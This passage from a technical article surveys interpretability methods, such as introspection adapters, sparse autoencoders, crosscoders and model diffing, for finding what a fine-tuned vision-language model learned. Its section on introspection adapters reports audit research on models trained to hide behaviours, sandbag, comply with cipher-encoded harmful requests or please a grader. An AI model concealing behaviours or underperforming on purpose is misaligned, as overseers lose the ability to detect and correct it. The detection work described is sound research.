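The plug-in test comes from work on text. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They froze all its weights, added one new vector to its vocabulary, and trained that vector on 2,100 examples. Each example was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. One word always came with flattering answers, another with wrong answers, and so on for seven concepts. No example described the concept. Because only the vector was trained, any definition the model gave had to come from that vector, the wording of the question and the model's earlier training.

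They collected definitions in two ways. They asked for synonyms, and they also gave the model a questionnaire of twelve open questions, such as what characterizes these answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the questionnaire answers into one long description. Then they replaced the new word with the synonym or the description and measured how much of the behaviour came back:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \text{ordinary answers}}{\text{training examples} - \text{ordinary answers}},$$

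where $x$ is the average measurement for the new answers, such as their length or a flattery rating. A score of 0% means that the wording had no effect, and 100% means that the answers matched the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
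| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but they may not be pure self-reports. Each question also contained the phrase "Give me a ___ answer", so Gemma's replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", where Gemini may have responded to how often Gemma used the word in its replies. This is less of a concern when asking a VLM about zorps, because a habit of saying "yes" to blue objects wouldn't show in its prose style.

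A score above 100% means the answers went further than the training examples, not that they matched them better. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. On a ten-point scale of wrongness, the training examples averaged 7.6, and a score of 127% corresponds to about 9.3. The description therefore produced cruder mistakes than the ones the word had been trained on, but this counted as success because the score measured only wrongness.

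Many of the synonyms seem to reflect the vector's starting word. Hewitt and colleagues started the vector for frequent use of "like" at the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. For short answers, the starting word was "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact" and "precise". A model usually processes a new word such as "zorp" as a series of familiar word fragments, which may similarly influence its definition of a zorp.

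The oddest synonym, "lack", came from an early, informal experiment with a word trained on single-sentence answers. It was one of ten synonyms the model listed, and the researchers thought it was wrong but tried it anyway. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, it gave little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the word cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, asking Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" was in one respect the better description.

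The choice of judge matters because a description can pass the test without helping the experimenter understand the concept. If the fine-tuned VLM defined a zorp with a word like "lack", an untuned copy might use that definition to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers perfectly, even if a person couldn't understand it. Adding a person as a second judge lets the experimenter check whether the words mean the same thing to people as they do to the model.

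According to the blog post, nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they learned. All seven concepts were about how to write, which language models have plenty of words for, whereas a zorp is a kind of thing to recognize in a picture. If the experimenter has trained only the vector for "zorp" in a frozen copy of the VLM, she could ask that copy the same questions.

### Training a model to report its own fine-tuning

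If models are poor at describing what they have learned, they might get better with practice. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a text model, each with a hidden favourite topic. One version, for example, worked basketball into its replies, but only if the user's message began with a particular code. They then trained a single extra LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these versions. Attached to any of them, it had to produce the right answer to "What topic were you trained on?" The method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, minimizes

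$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $M_i$ is the $i$-th fine-tuned version, $A$ the adapter, $q$ the question and $y_i$ the true topic. Only $A$ changes during this training.

With the model Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers on the 100 versions held back for testing scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Guesses based on the same model's answer without the adapter scored 1.21. The adapter did nearly as well when an invisible character instead of a code triggered the hidden topic, although its training included only codes.

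But the topic adapter could report only the type of information it was trained to report. Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the model on news stories that all expanded one headline, and trained a second adapter to state the headline. That adapter scored 4.22 on headlines, while the topic adapter scored 1.25. They also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code that triggered the hidden topic. It got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models, as expected from guessing.

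Shenoy, Yang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) extended the method in *Introspection Adapters*, using 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, most of them versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The models' behaviours ranged from mentioning tidal pools in every context to playing down fire risks. After the first round of training, the researchers added a second that rewarded accurate reports over plausible but false ones.

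The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had made in different ways. Each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours and extra training not to admit it. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description of their behaviour. An automated investigator with access to the adapter and ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

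The adapter also had clear failures:

- **Invented behaviours.** Attached to a model with no special training, it tended to report behaviours from its own training set.
- **Missing behaviours.** One model had 52 trained habits that all served to please an automated grader. The adapter brought out 16 of them, but the model never stated the aim behind them.
- **Missing conditions.** Nine models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed that seven of the nine had learned not to refuse, but none of the reports mentioned a cipher. With two models trained to underperform on purpose, it often reported underperformance but not the circumstances.

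The missing conditions matter most for zorps, because the experimenter already knows that the model answers both "yes" and "no" to "Is this a zorp?" She wants to know which property of the picture leads to "yes", which is the counterpart of the code or the cipher. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may be harder to report than a behaviour, because a model can start to carry out the behaviour but has to run a detector backwards to name the trigger. A zorp's property may be easier to report than their codes, which were random digits, because VLMs often talk about colours and shapes. Some of the training models of Shenoy and colleagues were also more like the zorp model. One always chose the cheapest home, so its answers depended on one property among several, and the researchers had removed explicit mentions of the rule from its training data.

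All of these were text models, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a fine-tuned VLM can report a category it learned from images. An experimenter could run one by fine-tuning several hundred copies of a VLM on different invented categories, with the cues crossed in training so that only one candidate rule on her list fits each category. She would check from each copy's behaviour which rule it uses, since the adapter should learn to report that rule and not the one she intended. After training the adapter on most of the copies and testing it on the rest, she could attach it to the zorp model. She should also attach it to the copy trained on shuffled labels, which had no rule to learn, so any rule it reports is invented.

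### Descriptions written from outside

Another approach leaves the model's own account out of it and searches for words that match its treatment of images. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, did this for CLIP and six similar models, which compare pictures with text but don't write. Their method, EX2, trains a separate language model to write descriptions that the image-text model rates as close to the pictures. The reward for a description $d$ of a class with images $D$ is

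$$R(d) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \tau \cos\big(f(x),\, g(d)\big) - \beta\,\text{KL},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, $\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants, and KL measures how far the language model has drifted from its original way of writing. Without the KL term, the training could settle on unreadable strings that happen to score well.

In tests of EX2 on seven models and six sets of pictures, such as birds, flowers and cars, the descriptions helped the model classify pictures better than a standard set of 80 phrases did in 33 of the 42 combinations. But many descriptions gave no information about the object, like "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. These empty descriptions accounted for almost all or a considerable part of the improvement in 26 of the 33 cases. Many of the informative descriptions concerned things no picture of the object shows, such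 as a bird being North American. For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions were empty, and 64% of the rest were non-visual.

These phrases probably score well because they resemble the captions the models trained on. They would explain a zorp poorly, yet a judge like CLIP might rate them highly. The descriptions also depended on which model was used to reward them. CLIP classified 73.7% of flowers correctly with descriptions tuned to CLIP, and 69.8% with ones tuned to another model, ALIGN. The reward measures only how well a description fits the members of a class, so "an object on a surface" would score well for zorps even though it fits non-zorps equally. For zorps, the reward would therefore also need to subtract the description's similarity to non-zorps.

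In *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024) searched for descriptions that separate classes, without using the classes' names. Each class has a list of attributes, and CLIP scores a picture by its average match to the list. A language model takes earlier lists, ranked by how well they worked, and writes a new one. The program keeps the lists that classify the training pictures best and repeats.

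They tested this on KikiBouba, two sets of invented categories whose pictures an image generator had produced from meaningless words. With the evolved lists, CLIP classified 79.2% of the pictures correctly in one set and 59.4% in the other. With the meaningless names themselves, it got about 39% in both. Showing the language model how earlier attempts had fared was important, since accuracy fell to 50.3% and 47.8% when the model was given one earlier list at a time instead of ten.

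Such lists can reveal a shortcut. The evolved attributes for squirreltail, a grass that is the only one of its group to commonly grow in dry places, were the names of desert plants. But like the classifiers trained to disagree, these lists show only what a model could use. To describe the fine-tuned VLM, the experimenter would replace the true labels with the VLM's own answers to all sixteen combinations, then search for words that reproduce those answers.

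Word-based methods can also miss a cue altogether. Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, examined classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The classifier multiplies each number in the image vector by a weight. The explanation method tries to rebuild its list of weights, $\beta$, from the vectors of chosen words:

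$$\beta \approx \sum_j c_j\, g(w_j),$$

where $g(w_j)$ is the text encoder's vector for word $w_j$. A large positive $c_j$ suggests that the classifier associates that word with the disease.

The researchers planted biases in the training data to test whether the method would find them. When they changed the brightness of one class of images, words such as "bright" or "dark" gained weight, as they should. Blurring one class raised the weight of "blurred" for CLIP but hardly for a medical version of CLIP. The researchers then made men more common among the sick and less common among the healthy. The weight of "male" barely changed, though it should have risen with the imbalance, and "female" had the higher weight throughout.

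The classifiers may not have used sex at all, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. But Bertolini and colleagues also found that the X-rays the method picked out as most typical of "male" and "female" matched the patients' actual sex poorly, and that CLIP's attention maps for the two words were almost identical. They conclude that the visual signs of sex in an X-ray probably don't correspond to the words for it. If a VLM used an unnamed feature of the zorp's outline, a method like this could likewise give every word a low weight, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that shape played no part.

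### From a description to verified differences

People can also propose descriptions of what a model learned, and a study of retinal photographs shows how to check them. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, which eye doctors normally can't do. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues looked for visible differences that a network might have detected. Their network was a plain image classifier, so they couldn't ask it to describe what it had learned.

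Researchers trained a model on retinal photographs from a collection of 4,746, then studied images that highlighted what had influenced its decisions. They used these images to form 14 specific hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ, not as evidence for them. On 100 new photographs, 9 of the 14 differences were statistically significant. They tested those 9 on 400 more photographs, correcting for multiple tests, and 5 remained significant. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more nodes and more branches, and covered more of the upper temporal part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

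The second test was necessary because some hypotheses pass by chance. If all 14 had been false and independent, testing at a 5% significance level would still have given at least one positive result 51% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{14}$). The five that survived probably overlap, since longer vessels with more branches would also tend to cover more area.

The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors' guesses were no better than chance or than those of 31 non-experts. After a brief session, they improved greatly (an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations). The descriptions had therefore taught people to do something that only the network could do before.

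This was close to a plug-in test, except that the researchers compared the doctors' answers with the patients' actual sex, not with the network's answers. The five differences are real features of eyes, but the network may rely on others. A later paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive, even after heat maps and quantitative analysis. The researchers could have tested whether the doctors were using the network's rule by checking whether the doctors made the same mistakes as the network.

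An experimenter could follow the same cycle with zorps, using the fine-tuned model's answers in place of the patients' sex. She would collect descriptions from the model, from an evolved list and from people who have seen the model's answers. She would test them all on one set of images, then test the successful ones again on a fresh set. She would then teach the descriptions that passed both tests to people who have never seen a zorp and compare their answers with the model's, including on images where the model's answers differ from the category she intended.

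### Answering with a picture

A model that can produce images may be able to show a concept that it can't put into words. *Show Me Examples* (Stracke, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task for this called Visual Concept Inference from Sets (VICIS). The model sees a few example images that share a property, and then a query image. It has to produce a new image that keeps the query's version of that property. The examples might all be squares in different colours, sizes and positions, and the query might be a red circle. The shared property is shape, so the right answer is a circle of any colour. A red square would suggest that the model had kept the query's colour instead of its shape.

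Commercial models from 2025 did badly even on a simplified version of the task, in which the query showed two things and the examples indicated which one to keep. Human judges accepted 46% of the images from Nano Banana and 40% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The models often ignored the examples and reproduced whatever dominated the query, such as a dog. This looked like understanding when the examples happened to call for the dog. A model that Stracke and colleagues trained specifically for the task reached 93%. On a harder version with a hierarchy of animals, it reached 56% when averaged over concepts.

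In these tests the model got the concept from images in the prompt, without fine-tuning, but the experimenter could adapt the idea if her fine-tuned model can edit pictures. She would learn little from asking it to draw a zorp, since a model that remembers the training images may draw 1111 whatever rule it uses. Stracke and colleagues had a similar problem. A model that copied the query would have had nearly perfect accuracy, so they also scored how varied the images were.

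She would learn more by showing the model a 0000 image and asking for the smallest change that would make the object a zorp. If the model only paints the square blue, "blue" is the leading candidate. If it also adds lobes, both properties may be necessary, or the model may have changed more than its rule requires. The model may also use different knowledge to edit an image than to answer "yes" or "no". She can check by showing it the edited image in a new prompt and asking "Is this a zorp?", then undoing the changes one at a time and asking again. If the answer is still "yes" after she turns the lobes back into a square, the lobes aren't necessary for the model to call that object a zorp.

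## Finding the learned concept in the model's activations

Different computations inside a model can produce the same answers, and even the same description of a zorp. An experimenter who has the model's weights can examine these computations more directly by recording the activations behind an answer, or by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Recording is easier, but only changing the activations shows what the answer depends on.

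### Reading a cue with a linear probe

A linear probe for colour takes the activation vector $h$ from one layer and position and computes

$$p(\text{blue}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The experimenter fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on images she has labelled blue or red, leaves the VLM unchanged, and tests the probe on new images. She should fit it on all sixteen combinations, because a probe fitted only on 1111 and 0000 could use shape or background instead of colour and still classify all of those images correctly.

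High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the model learned "zorp" to mean, since a probe fitted to the untuned model would probably do about as well. Comparing probe accuracy between the two models is more informative, specifically at the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. Suppose the colour probe's accuracy there rises from 60% before fine-tuning to 95% afterwards, while a texture probe stays at 60%. Fine-tuning has then made colour easier to read at that position, which is a good reason to test colour next. The answer may still not depend on colour, however, as in Huang and Chang's counting network.

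### Separating the cues in a mean difference

Subtracting the average activation for non-zorps from the average for zorps gives a direction that separates the two classes. Cohen and colleagues found their look-alike direction with a subtraction of this kind. With the zorp's training images, however, the result mixes all four cues. Suppose each cue adds its own vector to the activations, so that the average for combination $c$ is

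$$\bar h(c) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{4} e_i(c)\,u_i,$$

where $e_i(c)$ is +1 if cue $i$ has its zorp value and −1 if it doesn't. The difference between 1111 and 0000 is then $2(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)$. More photographs of the same two kinds would measure this sum more precisely but would not separate its parts.

The sixteen-way test set does separate them. For each cue, the experimenter computes

$$u_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{c} e_i(c)\,\bar h(c),$$

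which is half the difference between the eight combinations that have the cue and the eight that lack it. The other cues cancel, because each has its zorp value in half of both groups.

The same data can show whether two cues combine. To calculate the interaction between shape and colour, she replaces $e_i(c)$ in the formula with the product $e_1(c)\,e_2(c)$. Suppose some quantity in the model is 1 for objects that are both three-lobed and blue, and 0 for all others. Its shape effect, colour effect and interaction are each ¼. If the quantity is instead 1 for objects that are three-lobed, blue or both, the two effects are still ¼, but the interaction is −¼. Scimeca and colleagues' scores could not distinguish these two rules because they average over one cue at a time.

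A large shape effect means only that the model's activations differ between shapes. A tidy arrangement of activations also doesn't show that the model will label new objects correctly, as Boppana and colleagues' experiment illustrates.

### Removing and adding a direction

To find out whether the answer depends on colour, the experimenter can scale the colour vector to length 1, call it $v$, and remove it from the activations while the model is running:

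$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

The effect of removing colour depends on the image. If the model accepts anything three-lobed or blue, its answer for a 1111 image stays "yes", because the shape is enough. For 0100, a plain blue square on grass, the answer should change from "yes" to "no".

Removal sets the component along $v$ to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If red objects average 2 along $v$ and blue ones average 6, zero lies beyond the red average, on the side away from blue. The model might then answer "no" because the activation indicates an extreme red, not because the colour is missing. Setting the component to 4, halfway between the averages, avoids this problem.

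She can also add the direction, with $h' = h + \alpha v$. In this example, $\alpha = 4$ moves a red object's activations to the blue average. If the model then accepts a red square that it had rejected, moving the activations along the colour direction is enough to change the answer. At $\alpha = 40$ the activations are unlike those for any picture, so a "yes" would be weak evidence of what the model has learned.

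Directions for different cues may overlap. If the unit vectors for shape and colour have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing colour also removes $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the signal along the shape direction. The experimenter should therefore check that a shape probe still works after she removes colour, and that removing random directions has little effect. She should also ask the model an unrelated question, to check that she hasn't damaged it in general.

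### Sparse autoencoders and model diffing

Probes and mean differences can find only the cues that the experimenter thought to vary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f(h) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

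$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i(h)| .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most features at zero for any input, which helps because a model can store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions if the concepts' directions overlap and only a few concepts are active at once.

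For the zorp, the experimenter would look for features that are active when the model answers "yes" and inactive when it answers "no". One might respond to blue objects, and another to rounded outlines, a property she had not listed. Researchers name a feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

Most features of a fine-tuned VLM existed before it was fine-tuned on zorps. Model diffing narrows the search for the learned concept by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning.

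### Two studies of multimodal training

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied how a language model changes when it learns to handle images. Their VLM, LLaVA-MORE, joins the language model Llama 3.1 8B to a CLIP encoder. They took existing SAEs for Llama and trained them further on the VLM's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could compare its direction before and after:

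$$c_f = \cos\big(d_f^{\text{Llama}},\, d_f^{\text{VLM}}\big).$$

A low value means that the feature's direction turned a long way.

They compared the features at the text positions, not the image positions. The vectors at image positions come from the connector, and a dictionary learned from text fits them poorly. SAEs trained on image positions left 3.7% of the variation unexplained on average, compared with 0.5% for text positions, and the directions of their features changed sharply in the early layers. This would have made it hard to pick out changes in individual features. Text positions can still carry visual information, which reaches them through attention.

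When a prompt puts the picture first, a language model of this type computes the activations at the image positions without access to the question. Anything specific to "Is this a zorp?" therefore has to form at the text positions, which is another reason to look there.

The researchers kept features that were active for visual questions and whose directions had turned most (the top quarter). These made up about 5% of all features. Among them, the researchers looked for features that were active more often for questions about spatial relations. To exclude features that merely responded to words like "left", they replaced the questions with neutral instructions, such as a request to describe where the objects are. Removing the direction of one remaining feature, associated with "above", lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on related questions and by 0.1 points on general questions.

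An overlapping team later ran a larger study, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), on LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. They removed each direction at every layer so that later layers could not restore it. For the top spatial features, accuracy on spatial questions fell by an average of 10.1, 12.3 and 14.6 points in the three models, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. A typical feature probably matters less, because these are the largest effects the researchers found, and they measured each one on questions that strongly activated the feature.

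They also compared ways of choosing which features to remove from PaliGemma 2.

| How they chose the features | Change on spatial questions (points) | Change on general questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active for spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| As above, and also active for visual input and turned during multimodal training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| As above, and also active under neutral instructions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

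When features were chosen only because they were more active for spatial questions, the model turned out to need them for almost everything. Removing such a feature and measuring only spatial accuracy would wrongly suggest that it was specifically spatial. Likewise, an experimenter who removes a "zorp feature" has to check that the model can still name shoes.

Batra and colleagues then removed the same directions from a version of PaliGemma 2 that had its encoder and connector but had not yet been through instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Across ten features, the average drop in accuracy was 3.2 points before instruction tuning and 12.3 after it. For "right side of", the drop grew from 2.1 points to 30.6. Most of these directions therefore already had some effect, and instruction tuning made the model rely on them more. Part of the increase may be because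 the model answered fewer spatial questions correctly before instruction tuning and so had less accuracy to lose.

The two papers report identical control figures for five of the six features they both list, but they describe the controls differently. Naghashyar and colleagues say the figures measure the effect of removing random features, while Batra and colleagues say they measure the effect on non-spatial questions of removing the same feature. At least one description is probably wrong, though the effects are small either way.

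Both studies examined training on many kinds of question. To adapt the method, the experimenter would start with an SAE for her untuned VLM, train it further on the fine-tuned model's activations, and look for features that changed. A feature that responds to 1111 but not to 0000 could stand for any of the four cues, so she would measure its activity on all sixteen cue combinations before removing it.

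### When a shared concept looks new

A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength $f_j(x)$ for an input $x$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

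If the untuned (base) model does not use a feature, the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore took a base length of zero as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this sign is often misleading. They worked with text-only models, mainly Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The problem comes from the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep features sparse,

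$$\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big),$$

which can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

Complete shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a shared concept look exclusive to the tuned model. If a feature's strength is fixed at 1 and the concept contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activations, training sets the length $d$ of the feature's decoder vector for that model to minimize $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$. This gives $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, a contribution of 1.5 in the tuned model gives a length of 0.5, and a contribution of 0.9 in the base model gives a length of zero. The concept then appears to exist only in the tuned model, although it is 60% as strong in the base model.

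The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features for the two models. Suppose both models have a direction for blue. One shared feature adds $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert)$ to the penalty. Two features that are always active together, one for each model, add the same total, so the penalty is no lower for the shared feature. An experimenter who found the tuned model's copy might report that fine-tuning had created a concept of blue.

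To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new feature the base model's activations contain. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple of the tuned model's direction that best fits the base activations,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

and divides it by the same quantity for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the example of complete shrinkage, the ratio is 0.6. By this kind of test, most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat model were not.

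The proposed fix replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. This rule doesn't directly penalize direction lengths, and two copies of a concept take up two of the limited places when one would be enough. Most of the features that this version marked as new passed the test.

As a causal check, the researchers also added chat-specific features to the base model's activations and fed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK features ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking features by direction length did not identify the important ones.

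Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations, according to Minder and colleagues. A "zorp" feature could be a new concept, or it could be the old clover-leaf concept, now active whenever the prompt contains the word "zorp". To tell which, the experimenter would also need to test the feature's direction in the untuned model.

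### Small changes and constant traces

Fine-tuning on a single invented category may change the activations very little. A crosscoder mainly learns to rebuild what is common and strong, so it can miss such a change. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), addresses this by adding a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2 .$$

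The two matrices hold the feature directions for each model. The vector $z_\Delta$ contains only the 80% of features set aside for differences, so the shared features can't account for the change.

The method was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned text models, which had learned such things as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word. It found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten. An earlier variant succeeded with six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with four or five (the paper gives both numbers). The evidence was weaker for the model that had learned to prefer cats, because changing the feature had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

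Some of the directions also worked in the base model. Its responses initially denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but affirmed it after Kassem and colleagues added the direction found in the fine-tuned model. So a feature that stands out after fine-tuning can correspond to something the base model could already do. If adding a "zorp" direction to the base VLM made it describe clover, that would be evidence that "zorp" had become another name for clover.

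To check for false alarms, the method was run on two identical copies of a model. All the features had nearly equal lengths in the two copies, as they should. But this is an easy test, because any method that compares activations should find no difference between identical models. The copy fine-tuned on shuffled zorp labels would be a harder test, because fine-tuning changed its weights without teaching it the category.

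Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can also reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned text models with the originals in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions. The average often pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, it translated into words such as "culinary". An automated investigator that received this information and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the information, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with fifty prompts.

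The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the input. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, and replaced the fine-tuned activations' component along that direction with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

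Such traces depend on the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened them substantially, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs. The same paper examined three versions of a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, fine-tuned on medical, food or satellite images, and found almost no trace. Those datasets were more varied than the narrow text datasets. The investigator also couldn't send images to the models, which limited its follow-up questions. A zorp dataset repeats one question about two kinds of picture, so it is closer to the narrow text datasets, but nobody appears to have tested a VLM trained this way.

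Even a clear trace might reveal only that the fine-tuning was about zorps. A constant shift is the same for red and blue objects, so it can't show which cue the model uses. The experimenter can remove it by computing the change in each cue's effect:

$$\Delta u_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_c e_i(c)\big[\bar h^{\text{tuned}}(c) - \bar h^{\text{base}}(c)\big].$$

Any constant shift cancels, because $e_i(c)$ is +1 for eight combinations and −1 for the other eight. If the change for colour is large at the answer position and the change for texture is near zero, fine-tuning altered how the model represents colour there. She can then remove the colour direction to see whether the answers depend on it.

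### Blocking parts of the image

Experimenters can also intervene on part of the picture instead of a direction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using VLMs that they prompted but did not fine-tune. Their images, such as a peacock with three legs, a pink raven or a stop sign of the wrong shape, contradict what a model has learned to expect.

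They translated the activations at each image position into the words closest in meaning. They counted positions that matched "peacock" as supporting the usual answer, two legs, and positions that matched "leg" as supporting the correct one. Positions that matched both kinds of word counted as supporting the usual answer. They then blocked the answer from attending to the positions in that group, and compared this with blocking the same number of random positions outside both groups. The table shows accuracy on ordinary and altered images combined.

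| Model and task | No blocking | Random positions blocked | Positions for the usual answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, animal colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, sign shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B, counting legs | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-4 31B, animal colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-4 31B, sign shape | 92.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |

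Blocking some image positions made the models more accurate, which is hard to explain unless those positions had been pushing the models toward wrong answers. Blocking the positions that showed the correct answer lowered accuracy. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3% on counting legs and from 92.2% to 68.2% on colour. There was no matching test on random positions, so part of these drops could be general damage.

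The block applied only while the model was generating its answer, so the positions that held the question could already have received information from the whole image. If blocking some positions has no effect, the model may still have used them earlier.

For zorps, this test works best on the background. The experimenter can block the positions that show the wooden table and see whether a "yes" to 0001 becomes a "no". The test is much less useful for separating shape from colour, because the same positions show both. To separate those cues, she has to alter directions within the activations.

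### When behaviour and activations disagree

Suppose the fine-tuned model accepts every three-lobed object and rejects every square one, whatever the other cues. This behaviour suggests that it learned the concept "three-lobed". But fine-tuning has strengthened the directions for both shape and colour at the answer position, so its activations seem to suggest that it learned "shape and colour".

If "shape and colour" means a rule that requires both, the model's behaviour has already ruled it out, because the model accepts 1011 and that rule would reject it. No measurement of activations can overturn this, because which images the model accepts is a fact about its behaviour.

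The model might still represent colour without using it, as with the pink raven. Some image positions matched "raven" and others matched "pink", but the model answered "black" until Wang and colleagues blocked the positions that matched "raven". For the zorp, the experimenter can set colour to its midpoint in all sixteen kinds of image. If neither the answers nor their probabilities change, she has no evidence that the model uses colour. Another pathway in the model could mask colour's influence, so she should repeat the test at several layers at once.

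Colour might also affect the answer without ever deciding it. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are $4e_s + e_c$, where $e_s$ and $e_c$ are +1 or −1 for shape and colour. The probability of "yes" is then:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Three-lobed | 99.3% | 95.3% |
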